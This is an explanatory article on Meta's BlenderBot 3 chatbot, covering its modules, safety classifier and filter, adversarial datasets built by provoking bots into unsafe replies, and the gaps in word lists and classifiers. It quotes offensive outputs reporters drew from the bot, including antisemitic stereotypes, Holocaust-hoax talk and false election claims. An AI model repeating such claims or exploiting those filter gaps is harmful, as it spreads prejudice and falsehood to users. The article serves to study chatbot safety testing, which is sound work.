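# BlenderBot 3: Meta's public chatbot and the attempt to learn from its users, trolls included

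## What BlenderBot 3 was and why Meta opened it to the public

BlenderBot 3 is a chatbot that Meta, the company that owns Facebook, put on a public website on 5 August 2022. Adults in the United States could talk with it about almost anything, rate its messages and give a reason when they disliked one. Meta's researchers wanted to use these conversations and ratings to train a better and safer chatbot. They knew that some visitors would be hostile, and the project also tested whether a model could learn from the public without learning from people who set out to mislead it. In June 2023 they released a successor, BlenderBot 3x, trained on the data from the site.

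### The model and its predecessors

A language model is a program that estimates which piece of text is likely to come next, given the text so far. It writes a reply by adding one piece at a time. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. Developers usually train such a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model processes a very large body of text, much of it from the web. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as good conversations, to suit it to one kind of task. A classifier is a program that assigns a label to a text. BlenderBot 3 used a language model to write its replies and a separate safety classifier to label messages as safe or unsafe.

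The first BlenderBot, released in 2020, was an attempt to combine several conversational skills, including personality, empathy and knowledge, in one model of up to about 9 billion parameters. BlenderBot 2 followed in July 2021 and added internet search and long-term memory. For example, if a user talked about the American football player Tom Brady, the bot might bring up the NFL weeks later (Facebook AI, 2021). BlenderBot 2 was also safer in the developers' own tests. When they gave adversarial prompts to 2.7-billion-parameter versions of both bots, automatic tools flagged 23% of the first BlenderBot's replies and 5% of the second's, according to *BlenderBot 2.0*, a project page for ParlAI, the software framework that Meta's dialogue researchers used.

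For BlenderBot 3, the researchers switched to a new base model, OPT-175B, a general language model with 175 billion parameters that Meta had already made available to other researchers. They fine-tuned it for conversation. The new chatbot was about 58 times the size of BlenderBot 2. The fine-tuning data included the datasets behind the earlier BlenderBots, question-answering tasks, safety material, and a new collection that Meta (2022) said had more than 20,000 conversations on more than 1,000 topics. Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), the launch announcement, reported that human evaluators rated the chatbot 31% higher overall than BlenderBot 2 and found factual errors 47% less often. The researchers also made smaller versions with 3 and 30 billion parameters.

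### The argument for real users

Much of the fine-tuning data came from crowdworkers, whom researchers pay per task to talk to a model or judge messages. This is convenient, but crowdworkers talk because they are paid and have no particular reason to care about the conversation. Their topics and insults may differ from those of organic users, members of the public who use a system by choice and without pay. A model that does well with crowdworkers can therefore do worse with organic users.

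Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, the paper on BlenderBot 3x, that the best fine-tuning data should come from something close to actual use, and that such data is hard to get without releasing the system. They noted that web search companies had long improved their products this way. The same reasoning applied to safety, since a classifier trained only on crowdworkers' attempts at abuse may miss what the public comes up with.

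In *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots*, a study of BlenderBot's user interface, Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues (2023) listed the usual goals of releasing a research chatbot to the public. Besides collecting conversations and ratings, a laboratory may want to show off a new model, discover failures that appear only at scale, or compare versions on live users. They took no side on whether public release was wise. Xu and colleagues favoured it, but conceded that members of the public may not care enough to give useful feedback and that some will write toxic messages on purpose.

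Several of the same researchers had already tried the idea in a game. In *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning*, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2020) built a free role-playing game on LIGHT, a text-based medieval fantasy world. A human player and a model each played a character and took six turns each in conversation. An automatic judge awarded the player stars for staying in character. After each episode, the player could leave or start another, and the researchers used the share who continued as a measure of the model's quality.

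The researchers ran three rounds. In the first, the models had learned only from crowdworkers' dialogues. The researchers added 50,982 examples from the first round's players for the second round, and another 180,010 for the third. They tested each model on conversations from the game by having it pick the actual next line from twenty candidates. Accuracy rose from 81.6% to 84.6% and then to 87.6%.

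More data of almost any kind might have produced some of that rise, but players' data also did better than the same amount of crowdworkers' data. On a separate set of game conversations, a model trained on the players' data reached 83.6%, against 80.6% for one trained on the crowdworkers' data. The players' data cost about a fifth as much per utterance as crowdsourcing, since the only expense was advertising the game. The effect on live players was smaller but also positive. With the new data, the share who went on to another episode rose by 1.3 percentage points, give or take 0.7.

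Players also used the word "stab" 8.5 times as often as crowdworkers and "hug" 3.7 times as often, while crowdworkers talked more about peasants, crops and the harvest. More than 13,000 people had played by the time the researchers froze the data, compared with the 1,052 crowdworkers who wrote the original LIGHT dialogues.

LIGHT was much more sheltered than an open website, though. Its deployed models could only select replies from a list that the researchers had checked for offensive language, whereas BlenderBot 3 composed its own. Players had a score to protect, and a threat from a thief in a story is less offensive than the same threat from a digital assistant. The researchers could even train the model to imitate the players' own lines, on the assumption that an engaged player writes well. When they removed the lowest-scoring episodes from the training data, accuracy fell slightly, so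 even the worst data was of some use, but nobody could count on the same from anonymous visitors to a chatbot.

### Tay

The best-known public release of a chatbot had ended badly. On 23 March 2016 Microsoft introduced Tay, an experimental Twitter bot with the persona of a young American woman. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reported that within hours Tay was repeating users' offensive remarks and then producing racially and politically charged messages of its own. A Microsoft spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse the bot's "commenting skills". That explanation does not establish how much of the output was plain repetition and how much, if any, came from learning.

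Microsoft took Tay offline, and on 25 March its head of research, Peter Lee, published an apology (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Five days later, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter during a test, and it posted inappropriate tweets again, this time about drugs, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. When BlenderBot 3 began to embarrass Meta in August 2022, Fortune (2022) compared it with Tay.

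### Learning in batches

The parameters of the running BlenderBot 3 model stayed fixed while people talked to it. The comparison with Tay and Meta's own language could easily lead readers to think that every conversation changed the bot a little for the next visitor. In the title of its launch announcement, Meta promised a chatbot that "improves its skills and safety over time", and the researchers described their plan as continual learning.

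The researchers planned to retrain the chatbot in batches. They would collect conversations and ratings, train a new version on them, and then put that version on the site to collect more. Xu and colleagues ran their experiments on a fixed set of data from 5 August to 17 November 2022. They removed identifying details before using the data and paid crowdworkers to judge a sample of the messages. This work produced a separate model, BlenderBot 3x, and the paper on it came out ten months after BlenderBot 3 launched.

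Some features of the site could still look like live learning. The bot kept notes about the user and about its own persona, and used them in later replies. It could also search the internet and so mention recent events. Both features changed the model's input but not the model itself. The researchers could also replace parts of the system. By the time they compared BlenderBot 3 and BlenderBot 3x on the live site, both ran with a newer safety classifier than the one used at launch.

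A hostile user could provoke BlenderBot 3 into an offensive reply, but could not teach the running model to repeat it to everyone else. The offensive replies of the first days, such as the Jewish stereotypes that Hearing (2022) described in *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot*, therefore came from the model as Meta had released it, together with text from the conversation or a search, and not from retraining on data from the site's visitors. The danger from trolls was slower. Their messages and false ratings went into the same pool as everyone else's, and the next version would learn from them if the researchers could not pick them out.

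### Terms of access and release of the weights

Visitors had to be over 18 and in the United States. They had to acknowledge that the site was for research and entertainment only and that the bot might say untrue or offensive things. They also had to promise not to provoke offensive statements on purpose, a condition Meta AI stressed after the press reported such statements.

In its terms, Meta said it could release selected conversations for research and asked users to leave out names, addresses and other personal information. Users could withhold a conversation from release with a checkbox that was visible throughout the chat. A banner reminded them that the model had faults and that their feedback could help improve it. The deployment data therefore consists only of conversations and ratings that Meta collected on the site from users who agreed to share them.

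Meta was unusually open with the model itself. Google had published papers on its chatbots Meena and LaMDA but released neither model. ParlAI's *BlenderBot 3* let anyone download the versions with 3 and 30 billion parameters, along with code, training datasets and a logbook of the development work. The full version was available on request to academic researchers, people in government and civil society organisations, and industrial research laboratories. Running it required 384 gigabytes of memory on graphics processors, compared with 56 for the 30-billion version.

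### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Before the launch | Meta tries the system on a small number of users, whom it reaches through advertisements. |
| 5 August 2022 | Meta opens the public website and announces BlenderBot 3. |
| 8 August 2022 | Joelle Pineau, head of fundamental AI research at Meta, defends the demo after reports of offensive replies and says it has already gathered 70,000 conversations. |
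| 17 November 2022 | The period that the BlenderBot 3x experiments cover ends, with about 227,000 shared conversations. Collection continues. |
| June 2023 | Meta's researchers publish BlenderBot 3x, whose replies crowdworkers judge good more often than its predecessor's, and release over 353,000 conversations. |

The site was still running after the first round of retraining, when the researchers tested BlenderBot 3x on organic users there. ParlAI's project page gives no closing date for the demo.

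The small test before the launch complicates the argument for collecting data from real users. Xu and colleagues found that the people who came through the advertisements were much less adversarial than those who came later. They set off the safety classifier less often and talked far less about divisive politics or Meta. After the launch, articles and social media posts drew attention to the bot, and many visitors wanted to discuss those subjects, including Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The researchers thought that publicity and the site's design strongly affected how people behaved, apart from the quality of the model. Both groups were organic users, so data from "real use" depends a good deal on who uses the bot and why.

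## How a reply was produced and checked for safety

BlenderBot 3 used a single language model to decide whether to search the web and whether to consult its notes about the user. The same model wrote any search query, copied a passage from the results and drafted the reply. Separate safety checks screened both the user's message and the draft. If either was flagged as unsafe, the chatbot usually suggested changing the subject.

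### From the user's message to a draft

In its technical report on the chatbot, Meta AI called these steps modules. The same model carried out every module except the web search itself. A control code, a short marker in the input, set the task for each step. The rest of the input was usually the conversation so far, with each speaker labeled, and the output of earlier modules.

Suppose a user mentioned in an earlier chat that they have a small balcony. They now write that they will repot their lemon tree on Saturday, and they ask what soil to use. The table shows how the system processes this invented message.

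| Module | Input | Output in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Search decision | Latest message | "do search" |
| Memory decision | Latest message and stored notes | "access memory" |
| Search query | Whole conversation | "best soil for lemon tree in pot" |
| Web search | Query | Several pages about citrus trees |
| Knowledge response | Whole conversation and search results | "Lemon trees in pots need a light, free-draining mix." |
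| Memory recall | Whole conversation and stored notes | "I have a small balcony." |
| Final reply | Whole conversation, passage and note | "Lemon trees like a light, free-draining mix. Does your balcony get much sun?" |
| New note | Latest message | "I have a lemon tree." |

The model wrote a new note only when the latest message contained something worth keeping. If it neither searched nor used its notes, it picked out a subject from the conversation, such as the lemon tree, and based the reply on that.

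The model used only the latest message to decide whether to search, but it used the whole conversation to write the query and the reply. If the user then asked only "And which brand?", the model could not use the earlier mention of soil or lemon trees when deciding whether to search.

To train the modules, the researchers adapted existing datasets into about 4 million examples. For the search decision, they used trivia and other factual questions as cases where a search was necessary. They also labelled messages from conversations in which crowdworkers could look things up, according to whether the person had used outside information. For ordinary small talk, they used a rule of thumb, labelling a conversation as a case for searching if it mentioned a particular person, place or thing.

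Meta's researchers trained the model to copy the knowledge response directly from a source, to reduce hallucination, the tendency of language models to make up facts. The final reply could still misuse an accurate passage, because the model put it into its own words. In one of the researchers' own conversations, the bot recommended the Thunderbolt, a roller coaster at Coney Island, based on a Wikipedia article. According to that article, the ride had closed in 1982 and been torn down in 2000.

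Web search made the bot more current, though no more truthful. The researchers took 300 subjects from the news of July 2022 and asked BlenderBot 3 and InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, for the latest on each. Excluding ties, judges found BlenderBot 3 more up to date in 82% of comparisons and more specific in 76%. The two were almost level on truthfulness, at 51% to 49%, and InstructGPT gave the more sensible answer in 57%. InstructGPT often replied that it had heard nothing about the subject, and such a reply is unlikely to contain a false claim. BlenderBot 3 tended to copy from its search results, including outdated or badly formatted ones. The researchers also helped it by adding "news july 2022" to its queries.

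In another test, crowdworkers asked BlenderBot 3 to help them with a task and judged 64.8% of its replies good. They found 7.5% faulty because of a bad search query, 11.6% because of the search results and 8.2% because of the final reply itself. The search steps therefore caused more faults than the writing did.

The larger versions of the model could take in 2,048 tokens, or pieces of text, at a time. When the notes did not all fit, the system kept those that shared keywords with earlier messages, so it could drop a relevant note that used different words.

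The model made its search and memory decisions by always taking the most probable output. For the final reply, the 175-billion version chose each token at random from a pool of likely ones. At the start of a sentence, the pool held the most probable tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. It then narrowed with each token. For the *t*-th token of a sentence, the share was

*p* = max(0.3, 0.9 × 0.9^(*t* − 1)),

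so it reached its floor of 30% at the twelfth token and returned to 90% after a full stop. The researchers chose this method, called factual nucleus sampling, to keep the replies varied while limiting invented facts. It also meant that the same message could get a harmless reply on one occasion and an offensive one on another.

Users could click on a message to see the search query, page and passage behind it. A separate panel showed the bot's notes.

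### The safety checks in order

The system checked the user's message first. The safety classifier evaluated it in the context of the conversation, while a second program compared it with a list of keywords. If either flagged the message, the bot sent a reply that changed the subject. Meta AI wanted to keep the bot out of conversations it was likely to handle badly.

The bot had separate checks for users who seemed to intend self-harm or who raised a medical issue such as covid, and it sent them answers the researchers had prepared. A classifier for offensive language is poorly suited to these cases, because a person who talks about hurting themselves may write nothing offensive. A cheerful change of subject would also be a terrible response to that person.

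If the conversation went ahead, the same classifier and keyword list checked the model's draft before the user saw it. A flagged draft also led to a reply that changed the topic. The question about the lemon tree should pass all of these checks, so the user would receive the reply in the table.

The topic-change reply came from earlier work at the company. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) used a template in which the bot asked whether the user wanted to talk about something else, then proposed a subject picked at random from a list of 1,087 that people had judged safe. In their examples, the bot answered hostile messages by proposing Cheetos, Piccadilly Circus or the musician Gary Numan. The proposal became part of the conversation, so the model could continue on the new subject if the user accepted. BlenderBot 3 used a similar reply, and its website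 indicated when the system had avoided an inappropriate response.

An example from 2020 shows why the classifier needed context. A tester told the first BlenderBot about going to the park to take people's belongings when they were not looking. The bot replied that this sounded like a lot of fun and asked about pets. The reply is not offensive on its own. But chatbots of this period tended to agree with whatever people told them, so an unsafe message from a user often led to a friendly but unsafe reply.

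### What the safety classifier learned from

The researchers trained the classifier on three collections of messages that people had labelled. One of these, the Wikipedia Toxic Comments dataset, has about 150,000 comments and focuses on personal attacks. Each comment stands alone, though, and people commenting on Wikipedia do not write like people chatting with a bot.

Build-It Break-It Fix-It added more difficult examples. Crowdworkers tried to write offensive messages that an existing classifier would label safe. The researchers then retrained the classifier on the messages it had missed and repeated the exercise. This produced 16,000 examples, with fewer obvious insults. The messages still came from people and had nothing to do with the behaviour of a chatbot.

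For Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers try to provoke chatbots into unsafe replies. The crowdworkers marked each reply as safe or unsafe as it arrived, and three other crowdworkers later checked the labels. A message counted as unsafe if it was not acceptable in a friendly conversation with someone the speaker had just met online. The collection has 5,784 conversations and 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages are offensive, and the bots wrote a third of those.

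Many crowdworkers began by swearing at the bot, which helped little because existing classifiers already caught swearing. The researchers changed the instructions and suggested open questions about sensitive subjects. The crowdworkers then wrote fewer unsafe messages themselves and drew more unsafe replies from the bots. They also improved with practice, both between conversations and within them, as they found a particular bot's weak points.

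The new data improved the classifiers considerably. On held-out conversations from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, a classifier trained on all the data had an F1 score of 80.8, compared with 61.5 for the best one trained without the new data. The F1 score combines the share of unsafe messages that a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. A version that read only the latest message scored 78.3, so most of the gain came from the hostile examples and a smaller part from reading earlier messages. However, the test conversations came from the same exercise as the training data, and the public could be hostile in other ways.

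### A filter in place of baked-in safety

BlenderBot 2 had relied on baked-in safety, meaning its developers trained the chatbot itself to respond safely in unsafe contexts. BlenderBot 3 used a separate filter. Meta AI said earlier evaluations had found this safer without making the bot less engaging.

In the 2020 paper that reported those evaluations, Xu and colleagues built safety into a chatbot by altering its training conversations. They ran a safety classifier over the conversations, and wherever it flagged the latest message or the reply the model was meant to learn, they replaced that reply with one that changed the subject. After this training, the chatbot changed the subject without needing a classifier. The researchers had to limit the number of altered examples because a smaller model trained on too many of them changed the subject constantly.

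They then tested the two approaches on the 2.7-billion-parameter version of the first BlenderBot, using 180 hostile conversations. Each system wrote the next reply in each conversation, and three people judged whether it was acceptable.

| Version of the first BlenderBot | Acceptable replies |
|---|---|
| No safety measures | 55.0% |
| Baked-in safety | 75.6% |
| Filter with the same classifier that shaped the baked-in training | 87.2% |
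| Filter with a classifier also trained on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue | 94.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the baked-in version's 75.6% and the filter's 87.2%, because both used the same classifier. With another classifier, the baked-in version scored slightly higher, at 78.3%, but the filter still reached 83.9%. The filter probably does better because it applies the classifier's judgements directly to each draft, whereas baked-in training only teaches the chatbot to approximate them.

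The best filter also had an advantage because its training data closely resembled the test. Even so, about one reply in eighteen was unacceptable. The tests also used a much smaller chatbot than the one Meta released in 2022, though a chatbot's size matters less for a filter than for a method that retrains the chatbot.

The filter seemed to do little harm to ordinary conversation. The researchers showed people pairs of conversations and asked which speaker they would rather talk to at length. People chose the unfiltered bot over the bot with the best filter 53% of the time, a difference too small to be statistically significant. In friendly chats, this filter made the bot change the subject in only 0.3% of replies.

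Avoiding whole subjects disrupted conversations more than filtering for safety did. The researchers tried a classifier that flagged politics, religion, drugs, medical advice, and sex and relationships. Used alone, it made the bot change the subject in 8% of replies in friendly chats, and people preferred the unfiltered bot by 63% to 37%. Combining it with the best safety classifier raised the share of acceptable replies in the hostile test from 94.4% to 96.6%, and people no longer clearly preferred the unfiltered bot. The researchers still favoured the safety classifier alone for public use because the topic classifier interrupted so often.

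They also tried to make the chatbot safer by cleaning the Reddit conversations used in its pre-training. In tests with small models of 400 million parameters, a classifier flagged 15.9% of replies from the model trained on uncleaned data. Removing individual flagged messages lowered this to 5.8%. Removing every author with more than 12% of posts flagged lowered it only to 11.1%, although this left just 30% of the data. Evidently, many people who usually wrote inoffensive posts had also written a few offensive ones. Cleaning also has a drawback for a public chatbot, because a model trained without hostile language may respond badly to it, for instance by copying it.

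A separate filter takes extra computing power, and anyone who downloads the chatbot can leave the filter out. That second weakness mattered for BlenderBot 3 because Meta let anyone download the smaller versions. But developers can replace a filter without retraining the chatbot, and Meta's researchers did so while the site was running. They also brought back baked-in safety for BlenderBot 3x.

### Dull and evasive replies

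A chatbot that answers every message with "I don't know" would rarely offend anyone, but few people would want to talk to it. Xu and colleagues trained one version of the first BlenderBot to use the topic-change reply and another to use a vague apology that thanked the user for sharing. People preferred the original bot to the apologetic version by 60% to 40%, but had no clear preference between the original and the version that switched to a random topic, which at least gave them something to talk about.

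The 0.3% figure came from friendly chats with crowdworkers, though. A visitor who wanted to discuss a divisive subject, or to test the bot with insults, would probably see the topic-change reply much more often. If the classifier wrongly flagged a reasonable question, the user would get an odd suggestion to change the topic instead of an answer. Meta AI conceded in its launch announcement that avoiding sensitive subjects could make replies seem off-topic or less engaging, but it considered long-term safety worth some short-term loss of engagement.

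The model could give evasive replies even when the safety filter had not intervened. In one of the researchers' sample conversations, a person asked which games were available on a virtual-reality headset, and the bot never gave a direct answer. Users would find it hard to tell whether a safety measure had blocked a reply or the model had failed to produce an answer.

### Responding to complaints

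No filter catches everything, so the researchers also trained BlenderBot 3 to respond better after offending someone. Ung, Xu and Boureau (2021) had found in *SaFeRDialogues* that chatbots usually reacted badly when people objected to something the chatbot had said. Some defended the remark or insulted the person, and others ignored the complaint. Ung and colleagues traced this to the online conversations in the training data, where people often become defensive when criticised.

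A dataset of better responses was based on short excerpts from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, each ending with an unsafe message. Crowdworkers wrote an objection to that message. Other crowdworkers then answered the objection politely, without arguing, and moved the conversation in a friendlier direction. After a further check, 7,881 dialogues remained.

The first BlenderBot apologised in 19.2% of its responses to objections before this training and in about 90% afterwards. People also compared the retrained bot with a version that used a safety filter and topic-change replies. They judged the retrained bot's response more likely to lead to a civil conversation in 81% of comparisons and more engaging in 65%. The filtered version ignored objections more than any other bot in the study because it answered many of them by changing the subject, and it could not detect that a user was upset and respond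 to that.

The training also introduced problems. Five apologies made up 85% of the retrained bot's responses to objections. The bot could also mistake a user's offence on someone else's behalf for a complaint about itself. In one conversation, it mentioned that American women could not vote until 1920. When the user called this sexist, the bot apologised and promised to reflect on it. Ung and colleagues found such mistakes easy to provoke on purpose, but rare in ordinary conversation.

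The promise to reflect was also empty, because an apology did not change the model. The bot could make the same offensive remark in the next conversation, though the apology might encourage a user to keep talking and give more feedback.

About 6,000 of BlenderBot 3's 4 million training examples came from SaFeRDialogues. Meta AI tested the trained model using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text; lower is better. On SaFeRDialogues, the full-size BlenderBot 3 scored 6.2, compared with 10.7 for OPT-175B when the researchers gave it a few examples to follow. BlenderBot 3 had therefore learned what a polite response to a complaint looks like. These scores do not show how often it gave one on the public site, where a user who quoted the bot's offensive words back at it might trigger the filter on user messages and receive a change of topic instead of an apology.

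### Tests of the unfiltered model

The filter had to deal with whatever the model wrote, so the researchers also tested the model without it, using Safety Bench, a set of automatic tests for chatbots. In one test, the chatbot replied to messages in four settings, from safe conversation to deliberate attempts to provoke it. Three tools then checked the replies: a trained safety classifier, a list of banned words, and Perspective API, an online service that scores text for toxicity. The table gives the share of replies that at least one tool flagged.

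| Model, August 2022 | Safe | Real-world noise | Unsafe, not adversarial | Unsafe and adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3, 175 billion | 1.1% | 4.4% | 21.7% | 27.8% |
| BlenderBot 3, 3 billion | 5.0% | 13.3% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| BlenderBot 1 | 2.8% | 15.6% | 26.1% | 16.1% |
| OPT-175B, instructions only | 5.0% | 12.8% | 38.9% | 22.2% |
| OPT-175B, with examples | 6.7% | 13.9% | 28.3% | 30.0% |

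Meta AI concluded that the 175-billion-parameter version was largely safer than the others. It had the lowest figures in the first three settings, but under deliberate provocation the tools flagged 27.8% of its replies, compared with 16.1% for the first BlenderBot. It also did worse than the 3-billion version and than OPT-175B with instructions alone. This was the most worrying result for a chatbot about to be released to the public. The researchers left BlenderBot 2 out of the comparison because its safety training was part of the model.

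The three tools rarely agreed on which replies to flag. In the adversarial setting, the classifier flagged 23.9% of the full-size model's replies, Perspective API 12.2% and the word list 5.0%. Only 2.8% were flagged by all three. More than four-fifths of the flagged replies therefore contained no word on the list. Automatic tools miss some offensive replies and flag some harmless ones, so these figures are better for comparing models than for estimating how often a person would take offence.

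Another Safety Bench test gave the chatbot hateful statements and measured whether it went along with them. The safety classifier flagged 42.6% of the full-size model's responses as offensive, compared with 13.9% for the 3-billion-parameter version and 6.5% for the first BlenderBot. OPT-175B scored 43.1% with examples and 69.8% without. The full-size model's similarity to OPT-175B suggests that the new base model was part of the problem, since the 3-billion-parameter version had similar fine-tuning but a different base. But the two versions also differed greatly in size, so the test cannot separate the effects of base model and size.

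BlenderBot 3 did better on another measure in the same test. A program that classifies the tone of a text as positive or negative rated 55.5% of BlenderBot 3's responses to the hateful statements as positive, the lowest share of any model compared, against 62.9% for the first BlenderBot. A cheerful response to a hateful statement can imply agreement, but an angry one can be either a rebuke or a further insult, so neither measure is conclusive on its own.

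None of these figures describe what visitors to the website saw, because the filter was meant to catch such replies. The same automatic tests would have measured the filtered system poorly. As Xu and colleagues pointed out, a system that filters its replies with a classifier looks perfect when the same classifier grades it. Human judges are needed to measure how much still gets through.

### What the checks could miss

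A word list misses offensive sentences made of ordinary words. Xu and colleagues showed this by preventing the first BlenderBot from using any word on such a list. The bot still wrote much the same things with different words, and the share of its replies to Reddit conversations that a safety classifier flagged fell only from 10.0% to 9.1%. A second list brought the share down to 7.9%.

The classifier could do better, since Bot-Adversarial Dialogue includes insults and prejudice without swearing. But it was trained to recognise messages that people find offensive, and it could not check facts. A calm assertion that a disproved conspiracy theory is true may look like any other statement about politics, and so may a stereotype written in the tone of an encyclopedia. When Xu and colleagues ran an earlier safety classifier on conversations about politics, religion, drugs, medical advice and relationships,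 it flagged only 9.6% of the messages. Most of the messages may well have been acceptable, so the figure doesn't measure how often the classifier failed, but it does mean that a safety classifier does not flag most talk about sensitive subjects, including talk in which a false or prejudiced claim could do harm.

People also disagree about what is offensive. The crowdworkers who labelled the bots' replies estimated how much of the population would object, and they expected fewer than one person in ten to mind some of the replies. A classifier with only two labels needs a cutoff somewhere in that range, and some users will find any cutoff too strict while others find it too lax.

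Bias can affect what the model writes without making any one sentence offensive, and a filter that judges one reply at a time cannot detect such a pattern across many conversations. To measure this bias, Meta AI inserted the names of different social groups into the same sentences and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the results. For BlenderBot 3, 74% of the pairs of terms differed significantly, compared with 73% for OPT-175B, so fine-tuning for conversation had made almost no difference.

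Web search added another risk. Meta AI described checks on the user's message and on the finished draft, but none on the pages the search returned. If an innocent question led to an unreliable page, the model could repeat a false or prejudiced passage in its own friendly style, and the final check would apply only to that polite version. The researchers had trained the model to copy from sources so that it would invent fewer facts, but this could make the problem worse by teaching it to rely on what it found. The notes could cause similar trouble if a user's false statement passed the first check and the bot stored it for later.

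The researchers knew the checks would sometimes fail, and published two examples from their own conversations with the bot. In one, the bot gave an answer that could offend the user. The other was an unsafe exchange about a medical subject, which the system's special checks for medical issues failed to stop.

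## What the bot said in public and how Meta answered

Within two days of the launch, visitors were posting offensive and false replies from the bot that had passed its safety checks. BlenderBot 3 told several reporters that Donald Trump was still president, repeated antisemitic stereotypes about money and power, and insulted Mark Zuckerberg and Facebook. Other people who asked similar questions got harmless or even flattering answers. Meta kept the site open, arguing that such replies were rare and that public tests were necessary.

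### The comparison with Tay

Many reports compared BlenderBot 3 with Microsoft's Tay, and some assumed that it too had picked up its views from hostile users. Bloomberg's *Meta’s AI Chatbot Repeats Election and Anti-Semitic Conspiracies* (2022) described chatbots in general as software that learns from its interactions with the public. Popular Science blamed the users outright in its headline, *Meta’s new chatbot is already parroting users’ prejudice and misinformation*. The best-known examples came from a Twitter thread of 7 August by the Wall Street Journal reporter Jeff Horwitz (2022), who guessed that people had "pounded" the bot with messages for and against Trump.

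This explanation cannot be right, because Meta had not yet retrained the model. On 8 August Joelle Pineau wrote that, to improve the bot, Meta "will use" the conversations it had collected. Silicon UK's *Meta Gathers AI Data As Chatbot Calls Zuckerberg ‘Creepy’* correctly distinguished the bot, whose model was static, from Tay.

An offensive reply could still have come from the text used to train the model before the launch, or from the web pages its searches returned. It could also have been a response to what the user had already said, including anything saved in the bot's notes. The bot's word choice was partly random, so answers could also differ by chance.

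### Trump and the 2020 election

In Horwitz's conversation, the bot claimed that Trump was president and always would be. When Horwitz asked whether he still was, it answered "Yes of course he is!" and said he would still be president after his second term ended in 2024, according to Silicon Republic's *Meta’s new AI chatbot thinks Trump is still US president*. That weekend, a Business Insider reporter opened a new chat by asking who the current president was. The bot named Trump and mentioned his election in 2016. When the reporter asked about Joe Biden, it replied that he had run in 2020 and lost. Gruber (2022) quotes the exchange on the blog Daring Fireball.

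The bot could not have been following the user's lead in its first answer to Business Insider, because the question was neutral and nothing came before it. In *It didn’t take long for Meta’s new chatbot to say something offensive*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus suggested to CNN's Thorbecke that the cause was old training data, since Trump was still president in most of the older text.

That fits the first answer but not the second, since nothing written before the election could have reported that Biden lost it. The model may have repeated a false account of the result, or it may have invented the defeat to fit its previous answer, which was by then part of its input.

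The model had learned to search for answers to factual questions, so an outdated page could also have caused the error. Without the panel that showed a message's sources, nobody can tell whether the error came from training or from a search.

The bot also presented old news as current in a conversation that the journalist Joshua Benton published in Nieman Lab's *Blame Craig* (2022). It told Benton that Biden had said "yesterday" that covid misinformation on Facebook was killing people, a remark Biden had made more than a year earlier.

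### Antisemitic replies

Bloomberg reported that the bot had called it "not implausible" that Jewish people controlled the economy and had described them as "overrepresented among America's super rich". Covucci's *‘Overrepresented among America’s super rich’* gives the text of Horwitz's screenshots, which show the order of the conversation. Horwitz asked what the bot thought about American politics. The bot brought up Jews itself, with a muddled remark that conservative German-Jewish immigrants were now outnumbered by "liberal left-wing jews". Horwitz asked whether those people were bad. The bot credited Jews with a major part in the labour movement and women's rights, and then made the remark about the super rich. Horwitz asked only after that whether it believed people who said Jews controlled the economy.

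Horwitz's prompting explains only part of this exchange. He introduced the idea of controlling the economy, and the bot went along with it, as chatbots of this period often did. But the bot had brought up Jews and their wealth without being asked about either. The Jerusalem Post printed the exchange with Horwitz's comment that it came from a fresh browser and a new conversation, so notes from an earlier chat are an unlikely cause.

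The remaining possible sources are training text and search. The muddled history reads like a bad summary of an encyclopedia article, which could have come from either, though training text alone would have been enough. The Jerusalem Post also cited a warning from Meta's own researchers that the technology behind the bot had "a high propensity to generate toxic language and reinforce harmful stereotypes", even after a fairly innocuous prompt.

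Other reporters also got antisemitic replies. On 8 August the bot told Popular Science that Jews "certainly are" too influential, which sounds like agreement with a leading question. It then cited their intelligence and success in finance. When the reporter objected, it asked about studies that supposedly showed Ashkenazi Jews to be more intelligent than average. After a second objection, it apologised and asked about travel plans.

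In a test on 11 August, described in JNS's *Anti-Semitic robots?*, the bot asked what the reporter was reading. When the reporter said it was about the Holocaust, the bot asked whether they knew that many people thought the Holocaust was a hoax. Asked for its own view, the bot said the Holocaust had happened but that "they have been suppressing information for years". The reporter hadn't mentioned denial, so it must have come from training text or a search.

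A reporter for the Jewish news agency JTA spent an hour trying to bait the bot into talking about Jews. JTA's *BlenderBot, Meta’s AI chatbot, really, really wants you to check out its synagogue* reports that the bot instead kept inviting the reporter to an Orthodox synagogue, where it said the congregation watched films such as *Aladdin* during services. The bot told a colleague at JTA about a conspiracy theory that the Rothschilds had known about the September 11 attacks in advance and profited from them, but it called the theory "anti-semetic". The misspelling, which JTA took as a sign that the bot had used a disreputable source, is weak evidence of that, because a Vox article carried by Finimize found that the bot struggled with spelling and grammar in general.

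### Zuckerberg and Facebook

Another Business Insider reporter asked the bot about Mark Zuckerberg in two slightly different ways and got conflicting answers. It responded to "What are your thoughts on Mark Zuckerberg?" by calling him "a great guy" and praising his philanthropy, but when asked "Do you have any thoughts on Mark Zuckerberg?", it called him "too creepy and manipulative". The source panel listed information from Zuckerberg's Wikipedia page for both replies.

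The same page cannot explain opposite opinions, and an encyclopedia is unlikely to call anyone creepy. The judgement must have come from patterns in the model's training text. The small change in the question's wording may have changed the answer, but the randomness in how the model chooses words could have done so even if the question had stayed the same. Other users got answers ranging from "He is a bad person" to "He is my favorite billionaire!"

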